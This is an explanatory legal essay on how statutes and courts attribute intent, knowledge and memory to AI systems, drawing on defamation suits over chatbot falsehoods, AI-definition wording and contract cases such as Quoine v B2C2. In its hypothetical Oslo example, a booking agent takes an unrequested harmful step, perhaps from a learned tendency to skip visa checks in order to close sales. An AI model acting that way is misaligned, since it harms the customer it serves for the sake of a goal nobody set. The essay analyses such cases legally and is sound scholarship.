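# Legal and regulatory language for AI intent, knowledge and memory

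## What intent, knowledge and memory mean in law and in a machine

Under many legal rules, the outcome depends on what someone intended, knew or kept. A driver who aims a car at a pedestrian commits a more serious crime than one who fails to look. A company that keeps a customer's file after promising to delete it may owe that customer a remedy. Legislatures and courts developed these terms for people and later extended them to companies. Disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the question of how these terms apply to software, which can generate a defamatory sentence or make an unauthorised payment that no person chose.

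The mental element, or *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), is the state of mind that a legal rule requires. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that liability in free speech, copyright and criminal law often depends on it, and that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. A rule that requires intention might therefore leave the use of AI programs immune from liability. Ayres and Balkin do not regard the programs as the responsible actors, so the required state of mind has to be found in a person or a company, and the wording of the rule affects how hard it is to find.

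### One event, two descriptions

In October 2025 the American filmmaker and activist Robert Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for defamation. He listed 22 statements that he said Google's AI tools had generated about him between August and October, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) recorded that Google has not argued that the statements are true. The ABA Journal reported the suit under the headline *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. In the same article, a Google spokesperson called "hallucinations" a well-known issue for all large language models, the type of software behind chatbots. The industry uses the word for fluent output with no basis in fact.

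If the event is "the model produced a false output", a court needs evidence of what the software generated, who read it and what damage followed. It also needs evidence of whether anyone at Google knew of the problem beforehand and what they did about it. Screenshots, server logs, emails and witnesses can provide most of this evidence.

"The model lied" raises harder questions. To lie is to assert what one believes to be false, usually to mislead. A court that took the word literally would have to find that the software held a belief about Starbuck, and that its statement contradicted that belief and served an aim. The court would then need a legal reason to treat that aim as Google's, a step lawyers call attribution.

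The existing test requires none of this. Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, he must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication had that knowledge or recklessness.

The second description still helped Starbuck. He alleged that Google's chatbot had "admitted" to a deliberate, engineered bias against people whom Google's executives dislike politically. In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, and declined to rule out that the software could "review and understand its own programming and design" and had reported on it accurately. At that stage, Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, and the judge left the point open for re-examination after the parties had exchanged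 evidence. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had already called the supposed admissions red herrings. The post's view is stronger because of how a chatbot composes such a sentence.

### The ladder of mental elements

The clearest definitions of the mental elements are in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code binds nobody until a legislature adopts it, but Lehman and Phelps report in their encyclopaedia entry, *Model Penal Code*, that it has led a large majority of US states to change their laws. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan ranked four states of mind from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which requires no mental element, lies below them. The table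 uses the example of a man who burns leaves in his garden and starts a fire that destroys his neighbour's fence.

| Mental element | Test, in short | The bonfire |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is his "conscious object" to cause the result | He lights the fire in order to destroy the fence |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants to be rid of the leaves, but they lie against the fence and he knows it will burn |
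| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | He sees the wind carry sparks towards the fence and goes on |
| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk, and his failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | He never notices the wind |
| Strict liability | None: causing the result is enough | He took every sensible precaution, but a local rule makes whoever lights a fire pay for what it burns |

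A person who foresees a result without wanting it causes that result knowingly but not purposely. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die but wishing that he would not. The advocate kills the guard knowingly. Recklessness differs from negligence in that it requires awareness of the risk.

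Other rules in the Code also make proof easier. Evidence of a higher mental element also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If an offence names no mental element, recklessness is enough. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. These rules still concern actual knowledge, meaning awareness of the fact. Constructive knowledge, which the law imputes because a reasonable party would have discovered the fact, is closer to negligence.

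Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on a person's mental state, which the Code describes with the words "conscious" and "aware". Negligence and strict liability do not depend on it, so they are much easier to apply when software caused the harm. The Code also defines an "act" as a bodily movement, and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. Under those definitions, a prosecutor cannot charge a chatbot with any crime. US federal law has no uniform definitions of the mental-state terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea*, so if a federal drafter writes "knowingly" into an AI statute without defining it, judges will have to decide what it means there.

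In civil cases, negligence usually means a lack of reasonable care and doesn't require a "gross deviation" from it. A Georgia case shows where negligence ends and strict liability begins. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued its maker, OpenAI. He argued in his brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), that the company was reckless because it knew ChatGPT had "a proclivity to invent lies" and left it running. He also argued that releasing such a product was negligent.

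The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In the order, quoted on Eric Goldman's blog in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), the judge reasoned that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Walters' theory would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability. The judge also ruled for OpenAI because a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, and because Walters could show no recoverable damages (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Goldman's blog criticizes the negligence ruling because, if care means industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which judges will measure it.

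Strict liability avoids that problem, but it makes careful parties liable too. It is rare in criminal law. The Code confines it to minor violations and to offences outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended it. Civil law has long applied it to certain dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* summarises the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's argument that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same class as keeping wild animals.

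### How courts infer a state of mind

Nobody can observe another person's mind, so courts infer a defendant's state of mind from conduct. A model jury instruction from the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, allows jurors to consider what the defendant said, did and failed to do, and any other facts that may prove what was in the defendant's mind. Prosecutors can also rely on wilful blindness, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts.

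Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, draws on a California case, *People v. Knoller*. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been involved in about 30 alarming incidents. Neighbours and professionals urged her to muzzle and train them, but she still walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, and they killed a neighbour. The warnings and the incidents were strong evidence that she knew the danger.

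Courts rely on similar clues in defamation cases. Judge Adams listed a fabricated story, a story so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, a motive to harm the plaintiff, and a refusal to acknowledge a known or suspected error.

Such inferences depend on experience of how people behave. A journalist who cites a nonexistent article almost certainly knows it does not exist, because people seldom invent sources by accident. Starbuck alleges that Google's tools fabricated sources, and Judge Adams counted this in Starbuck's favour. Fabricated sources are weak evidence of a language model's "state of mind", since the same process generates real and fictitious citations, but they could be strong evidence about Google if its staff had seen them and done nothing.

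### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The function takes those tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that developers set by training. A model may have trillions of them, according to Just Security.

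Training starts with random weights and an enormous collection of text. The software runs a passage through the model and compares the probabilities the model computes with the token that came next in the text. It scores the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to that token, so a *p* of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30 and a *p* of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over a vast number of tokens. In later stages, developers add examples of good answers. They also have people or other software grade the model's outputs, and adjust the weights to make highly graded answers more probable.

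When a user types a prompt, the trained model computes a score *z* for each possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T*, the "temperature", is a setting that controls how likely the software is to choose a token other than the top-scoring one. Suppose the text so far is "After the trial the singer was", and the only candidates are "acquitted" (score 2), "convicted" (1) and "deported" (0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software draws one at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. If the singer was acquitted, roughly one answer in four will wrongly state a conviction. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to 12 per cent. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers, which makes it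 harder to prove what a given reader saw.

Training can make true sentences more probable, but the basic loop has no step that checks whether the finished sentence is true. Developers can add one, such as a web search whose results go into the prompt. A chatbot's statements about its own design come from the same loop, and they can be accurate only if the training data, the prompt or a connected file contained the information.

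An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. A user or company supplies a goal, such as "book the cheapest flight to Oslo", and the program gives the model access to tools such as a browser or a payment system. The model generates a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next command. This may go on for hundreds of steps, and the person who set the goal may never see the intermediate ones. The agent can therefore take a harmful step that nobody asked for, and a court then has to look for fault in the goal, the agent's permissions or its supervision.

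### Three kinds of machine memory

People speak of an AI system "remembering" in three different senses, and the evidence differs for each.

The weights hold the results of training and stay fixed until a developer changes them. They contain no entry that someone could look up under a person's name, but a model can sometimes reproduce a training text almost word for word, which lawyers and engineers call memorisation. The context is the text of the current conversation and serves as working memory. It includes the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any instructions the company has placed before them. If a user corrects a chatbot and it apologises, the correction stays in that context and doesn't affect what the next user reads. Stored files and logs are ordinary records on a company's computers. A product that "remembers" its users typically saves notes in a file and copies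 them into later prompts.

Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbot admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. A model's weights do not keep a running count of readers, so the figure could be genuine only if the chatbot had access to usage logs. Judge Adams treated it as possible that Google's AI tracks the users it provides information to. Google's engineers can settle the matter by producing the logs or showing that the chatbot could not read them.

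Starbuck also wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. The letters themselves changed nothing in the model, because staff would have had to retrain it, add an instruction to its context or filter its output. But the letters may well have given people at Google knowledge, and actual malice depends on their knowledge rather than the model's.

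### Mechanistic, agentive and functional wording

A mechanistic description covers only inputs, processing, outputs and effects, as in "the system generated a false statement about Starbuck, and users read it." In an agentive description, the system itself seeks, knows, deceives or remembers, as in "the system lied about him." A functional description attributes intent or knowledge when stated, observable conditions hold, without any claim about inner experience. For instance, a drafter might provide that a company knows of a false statement once it has received written notice identifying it, or that a system pursues a goal if it keeps reaching the same result by new means when someone blocks the old ones.

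Mechanistic wording keeps a court close to what can be proved, but a defendant can use it to avoid blame, since "an error occurred" names nobody. Just Security observes that the unpredictability of these systems arguably shields their makers where a crime requires knowledge or wilfulness. Agentive wording is how most people talk, and it can describe an agent's long series of steps far more briefly than an account of its computations could. But it risks casting the software as the wrongdoer, when software cannot pay damages or serve a sentence. Functional wording makes liability depend on the conditions it sets, and a badly chosen condition will make innocent people liable or let careless people escape liability.

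Accountability depends on who must answer, to whom, and on what proof. The party that must answer is usually the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, or the deployer, which uses it in its own activity. Google, as provider, must answer to Starbuck, who will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice if his case reaches trial. Florida's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for a fatal shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location before the shooting. OpenAI would answer to the state in that case, and Ramsden and Loring (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, consider *mens rea* the central difficulty.

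In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for search queries, are the company's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). A court can decide whose words they are without deciding what the software believed. Google has said it will appeal, according to *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026).

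## Choosing the words that define an AI system

When legislators define an AI system, they adopt a view of what kind of thing it is, usually several pages before any rule on liability. If the definition refers only to processing and outputs, lawyers will read the rest of the statute as a law about tools, but if it says that the system "perceives" things and has "objectives", they can argue about what the system was trying to do.

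Suppose a travel agency buys an AI booking agent from a software company and puts it on its website. A customer asks for the cheapest flight to Oslo. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket through a country that requires a visa she doesn't have, and she loses the fare. Nobody at either company chose that route. The definition of an AI system partly determines whether the purchase served someone's goal, and whose.

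### Whose objectives

The U.S. Code (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress took this almost word for word from a 2019 definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union followed the revised version in Article 3(1) of its AI Act.

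"Human-defined" implies that a person set every objective, but it does not identify the person. In the Oslo case, the software company trained the model to earn high grades, the agency instructed it to complete bookings, and the customer asked for a low price. Training can also produce tendencies that no human defined. If graders preferred answers that ended in a sale, the agent may have learned to skip questions about visas. The system would still meet the US definition, which depends on what a system "can" do, but the term "human-defined" would not help the customer show whose objective cost her the fare.

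The EU wording covers the learned tendency. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), explicit objectives are goals that the developer encodes directly, such as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may come from the training data or from interaction with the environment. This wording is functional, so a court could accept a thousand booking logs as evidence of an objective without finding that the software wanted anything. But the guidelines set no standard for the deduction, so two experts could deduce different objectives from the same logs, such as "minimise the price" and "close the sale".

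An implicit objective doesn't make anyone liable. It is one of seven elements that bring a system within the Act, and the Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the other words do

In the EU text, the word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software. People infer by reasoning from evidence, and an international technical standard that the Commission cites also defines inference as a kind of reasoning. The Commission uses the word more broadly, to include the building of a system when machine learning derives a model from data, as well as expert systems that apply encoded human knowledge. A spam filter therefore infers in this sense without any need to prove that it reasoned about an email.

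The outer boundary is less clear. The guidelines exclude software that only executes rules written by people, and simple predictors such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They also exclude a chess program that searches moves with a fixed evaluation formula, but include early medical expert systems whose knowledge also came from people. They list linear and logistic regression among the established optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, and the Act lists the assessment of creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Such a lender could argue that it has no AI system. It might well lose, because the passage concerns tools for optimisation and the Commission wants each system assessed on its own characteristics. Even so, a rejected applicant would have to show that the scoring model counts as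 an AI system before anyone examined the refusal.

In the Act, "autonomy" means less than the self-government the word suggests. A system needs only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". It qualifies even if a person supplies every input by hand, provided that nobody specifies the output exactly. Calling a system autonomous gives its provider little excuse for harm, since the Commission says providers should consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight.

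"Adaptiveness" means that a system can keep learning while in use. The Act provides that a system "may" have this feature, so a language model with fixed weights still counts as an AI system. If a system adapts, the same input can give a different result a month later, so an injured person will need a record of the version that was running at the time.

Under the Commission's test, a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it with no human step in between. The test is mechanical, although the Commission's description of decisions as "conclusions or choices made by a system" makes the system sound like an agent. The flight purchase was a decision, while a list of flights would have been a recommendation. The customer can prove this from the design of the website.

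Of the three texts, the US one has the most human-sounding verbs. Under its remaining clauses, which a Saint Louis University library guide reproduces, AI systems use inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments", abstract those perceptions into models and "formulate options for information or action". In practice, these verbs describe sensors or data feeds, statistical analysis and outputs. The text doesn't mention "content", which the OECD and the EU both list as an output. A chatbot's answer can still fit the definition as a series of predictions, a reading the Commission accepts as technically possible. Congress wrote the definition for a chapter on federal AI research and policy, so it gives the Oslo customer no claim, although other legal texts borrow it.

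### Intended purpose

The AI Act reserves the word "intended" for people and companies. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The Commission gives the example of a corporate assistant whose objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. That purpose depends on factors outside the software, such as the instructions for use and how the company fits the assistant into its work.

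Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the "use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. An investigator can therefore establish the intention from documents, without asking what any engineer had in mind.

If the software company's brochure promised an agent that "books any trip from start to finish", the Oslo route was within the intended purpose. If the instructions limited the agent to domestic flights, the travel agency's conduct matters more, because it used the agent for something else. Where a system could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, a deployer that changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The Act gives the customer no claim for damages, but she could use the brochure and instructions as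 evidence in a claim under national law.

This approach is weak because the provider writes the documents, so a company can state a narrow purpose and still sell to everyone. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the stated purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour. This works less well for a general chatbot, whose stated purpose may be to help with almost anything.

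### Deeming provisions

A deeming provision requires courts to treat something as true for a stated purpose, whether or not it is. Drafters use one when a question has no good factual answer, such as who was driving an empty car.

US contract law has long used a similar device. A contract normally needs the assent of both sides, and a program cannot assent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, calls a program that acts "without review or action by an individual" an "electronic agent". Under the Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. A federal statute of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

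The travel agency therefore cannot avoid the sale by arguing that none of its staff approved it. But the rule also binds the customer, whether or not the deal was sensible. The uniform act lets individuals undo some of their own errors when a program gave them no chance to correct them. She made no error, so that probably won't help her, and she would need another ground for undoing the sale, such as a misleading statement on the website. The word "agent" may also mislead her, because a program owes none of the duties that a human agent owes to the person who appoints them.

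In state driving laws, the choice of legal fiction determines who or what counts as the operator of an automated vehicle. Florida's first statute on autonomous vehicles, from 2012, treated the person who engaged the technology as the operator. In 2019 the legislature amended it so that the automated driving system, when engaged, "shall be deemed to be the operator" for the purposes of the state's traffic chapter, unless the context requires otherwise. A 2017 Texas statute instead treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws.

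If a driverless car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the operator under the 2019 Florida wording is software, which cannot pay a fine or damages. A passenger benefits because she was not the operator. The cyclist has to sue a company on other grounds, such as a defective product or poor maintenance. Florida courts have long held vehicle owners liable for the negligence of people they allow to drive, but the deeming clause does not settle whether that rule applies when the driver is a program.

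Under the Texas wording, the police can cite a legal person, and the cyclist can use the traffic violation to support a negligence claim. The wording doesn't make the owner liable in damages, because "solely" limits the legal fiction to traffic compliance. Ownership may also be disputed, since a buyer may own the car while the manufacturer keeps the software and licenses it. Of the two clauses, the Texas one does more to keep someone answerable, because it identifies a party that can appear in court.

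### Laws that deny sentience or personhood

Some US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's one-sentence statute, enacted in 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. In 2024, Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and weather, among other things. Utah's list suggests that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of nature as about AI.

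These statutes prevent a court from treating an AI system as a holder of rights and duties that could own property or be sued. They do not change the liability of providers, deployers and users. Starbuck's claim against Google, for instance, does not depend on the chatbot being a legal person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and bar anyone from treating them as conscious or self-aware. A judge could still find that a system pursued a goal in the functional sense. The declaration might affect arguments like that of Starbuck, who relied on a chatbot's supposed insight into its own design.

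Declaring by law that a machine has no mind can also help a defendant. If a rule requires knowledge and no employee saw the software's output, the company can argue that nobody knew, since the software legally cannot know anything. The Ohio bill addresses this risk in separate clauses that make owners and users responsible for harm and keep developers responsible for defects. Those clauses would do more for an injured person than the declaration. Similarly, under a 2024 Utah consumer law, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

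### Quotation marks and a new name

Writers who distrust a word sometimes keep it but put it in quotation marks. In November 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave a non-binding opinion on a Hungarian publisher's copyright claim against Google. The Spanish version of the press release on the opinion, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), describes language models as networks that can "understand" and generate language and that developers have "trained", with no quotation marks around "generate". Itps "train" in quotation marks again when it describes the publisher's allegation, but not when it discusses the legal questions.

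The same press release puts quotation marks around "press publications", a term from an EU directive, so a reader can't tell whether the marks signal doubt or a borrowed phrase. The Advocate General's reasoning on responsibility doesn't depend on which is meant. He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible for infringing uses that are inherent in its business model, or that it has not taken credible and effective steps to counter. Neither condition requires the model to understand anything. In a statute, where every word may decide a case, a drafter would do better to define "train" or replace "understand" with "process".

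On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order applies to future non-statutory documents and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts as they are. The order uses the existing definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), so "Super Intelligence" still means a system with human-defined objectives. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) also describes this as a change of name only.

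Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. On 4 December Trump called the word "a much more accurate term". Under the order, it also covers systems of ordinary ability. The definition would not support a company that blamed a "super intelligence" for a bad booking, but the name might still impress a jury.

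Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that "SI" and "AI" may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context. For example, a supplier's federal contract might mention only "SI" while its insurance policy mentions only "AI". The cross-reference to section 9401(3) reduces this risk for now. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of the new term "SI", and any new wording that Congress adopts could change which systems the law covers.

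| Wording | What it assumes | What it makes provable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human-defined objectives" (U.S. Code) | A person set every goal | Goals in instructions, prompts and training plans | Does not identify the person, and misses goals that emerge in training |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" (OECD, AI Act) | Behaviour can reveal a goal | A tendency visible in logs and tests | Sets no standard for deducing the goal |
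| "Infers" (OECD, AI Act) | AI differs in kind from ordinary software | Which technique the developer used | Invites disputes over simple statistical models |
| "Intended purpose" (AI Act) | Intention belongs to the provider | What the provider promised in its documents | The provider can write the purpose narrowly |
| "Electronic agent" (uniform act) | The program is its user's tool | A contract that no individual reviewed | Binds people to bad bargains as well as good ones |
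| System deemed the operator (Florida, 2019) | Software can fill a driver's role | That the passenger was not the operator | The operator cannot pay |
| System's owner deemed the operator (Texas, 2017) | A legal person stands behind the software | Whom the police can cite | Covers traffic compliance only, and ownership may be unclear |
| "Nonsentient", or no personhood (Ohio bill, Idaho, Utah) | The danger is that courts will treat AI as a person | That the software is not the liable party | Does not identify who is liable |
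| "Super Intelligence" (2026 order) | A name can change while its meaning stays fixed | The same as section 9401(3) | Suggests abilities that the definition does not require |

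## Deciding whose state of mind counts

Even when software meets a statute's definition, a court may have to find a state of mind. If the software acted on its own, there may be no person who thought about the act. The court can look for an earlier human decision and ask what the person who made it knew, or it can hold that the rule requires no state of mind and ask only whose act it was.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

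The most detailed judicial answer so far comes from the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing buy and sell orders itself, through a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the old orders ran out.

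Two traders on the exchange had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts at the few prices left in its order book, calculated that their collateral was too small, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

The seller was B2C2, a trading company whose own program ran almost without human involvement. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether because the program needed a starting price to run. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine found out the next day and reversed the trades.

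B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side had only constructive knowledge of the mistake but also behaved unconscionably. Under either rule, the judges had to decide what B2C2 knew, although nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened.

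### Why the programmer's knowledge counted

Quoine asked the court to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the trades, with the market information in front of them. Four of the five judges rejected this as "wholly artificial". Both sides had chosen to let programs trade for them, and neither had bargained for a right to review the results.

The majority instead worked backwards from the output to the programmer, and held that the programmer's state of mind was the relevant one. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the programmer's instructions had fixed every price in advance.

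The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The appeal judges also considered what he knew up to the moment each contract was formed. Otherwise a trader could write a program innocently, learn of a fault on the exchange, and leave the program running to profit from it. They also held that a programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. It would be enough that he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

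On the evidence, Boonen had not done so. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. His main aim was to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price unlikely and had never considered people trading with borrowed funds. At 6.15 the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that the email showed only what he knew after the trades, and Quoine lost on the contract claim.

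The majority also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That holding was enough to defeat the first version of the defence regardless of what Boonen knew, so a later court may have some room to depart from the programmer test.

In his dissent, Judge Jonathan Mance objected that the test requires "prophetic foresight". A programmer can rarely know in advance that every future trade at a given price will be a mistake, so the side that gains from a malfunction will nearly always keep its windfall. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen's email showed what such a trader would have thought. Nobody else had since acquired rights in the bitcoin, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

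The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, and it left the loss with the company whose oversight led to the trades. But Mance pointed out that the same trades could have happened without any oversight, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

### When the output is sampled

The programmer test depends on tracing an output to a human instruction, but a language model's answer is drawn at random from possible answers that no engineer wrote. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article about Singapore contract law, uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state counts in such cases.

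The majority's reasoning worked because Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so determinism is not quite the right dividing line. A developer can make a language model's answers largely repeatable by setting it to take the top-scoring token every time, but nobody chose or foresaw those answers. A program that picks at random between two prices is not deterministic, yet its author knows both prices.

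Suppose an airline lists a business-class seat to Oslo at 4 euros instead of 400, and the travel agency's booking agent buys 200 of them, one at a time. No engineer wrote an instruction about 4-euro fares. Parts of the *Quoine* test would still apply:

- If the agency's prompt told the agent to look for pricing errors, that instruction is as good as evidence about Boonen's fallback price.
- If testers had seen the agent buy mispriced tickets and the company released it anyway in order to profit, they had the relevant knowledge before any contract existed.
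- If an employee of the agency noticed after 50 purchases and let the agent continue, the agency knew of the mistake when it made the other 150.

If none of this happened, the agency would probably keep the tickets under the majority's test but lose them under Mance's, since any travel agent who looked at the fare would see the error. Mance's test is functional and requires no evidence about training. But it works only for errors that are obvious to anyone who looks, and the court has to imagine an observer who was not there.

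Boonen was also a director of the company that used his program. By contrast, a travel agency that buys an AI agent from a software company employs none of the people who trained it, so judging the agency by what they knew would be odd. The Singapore Court of Appeal referred to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", so a later court could look to the deployer's knowledge instead.

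### A letter that was not a decision

None of the judges in *Quoine* thought the lack of human attention had prevented a contract from forming. Contract law generally judges outward conduct. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a US case in which the court held a man to the sale of his farm even though he claimed he had been joking when he agreed to it. They argue that when software makes a contract, the decision to deploy it for transactions supplies the required intent.

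In public law, the absence of human thought can decide a case. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An officer keyed some details into a template system, which generated and sent a letter he had not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, by a set date. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and refused to cancel most of the interest.

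In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally read as a full settlement, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that the office had made no decision to cancel the interest unless someone there had reached that conclusion in their own mind and then expressed it outwardly. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that in October the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

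Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the usual expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether sending the letter was within the office's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and then signs a faulty typescript without checking it.

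Kerr's test is better suited to automation. Under the majority's rule, an authority can disown its software's output by proving that no official thought about the matter, so its position is stronger when its staff check less. The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted this. The ruling is a limited precedent for AI because the software only filled in a template. The court also did not consider Pintarich's arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter, because he raised them too late. A legislature can avoid the problem with a deeming provision, such as the one Kerr cited from an Australian statute on business names, which treats a computer program's decisions as the agency's own.

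### Chatbots that misinform and promise

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The famous claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal member's own reading of this argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages,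 plus interest and fees.

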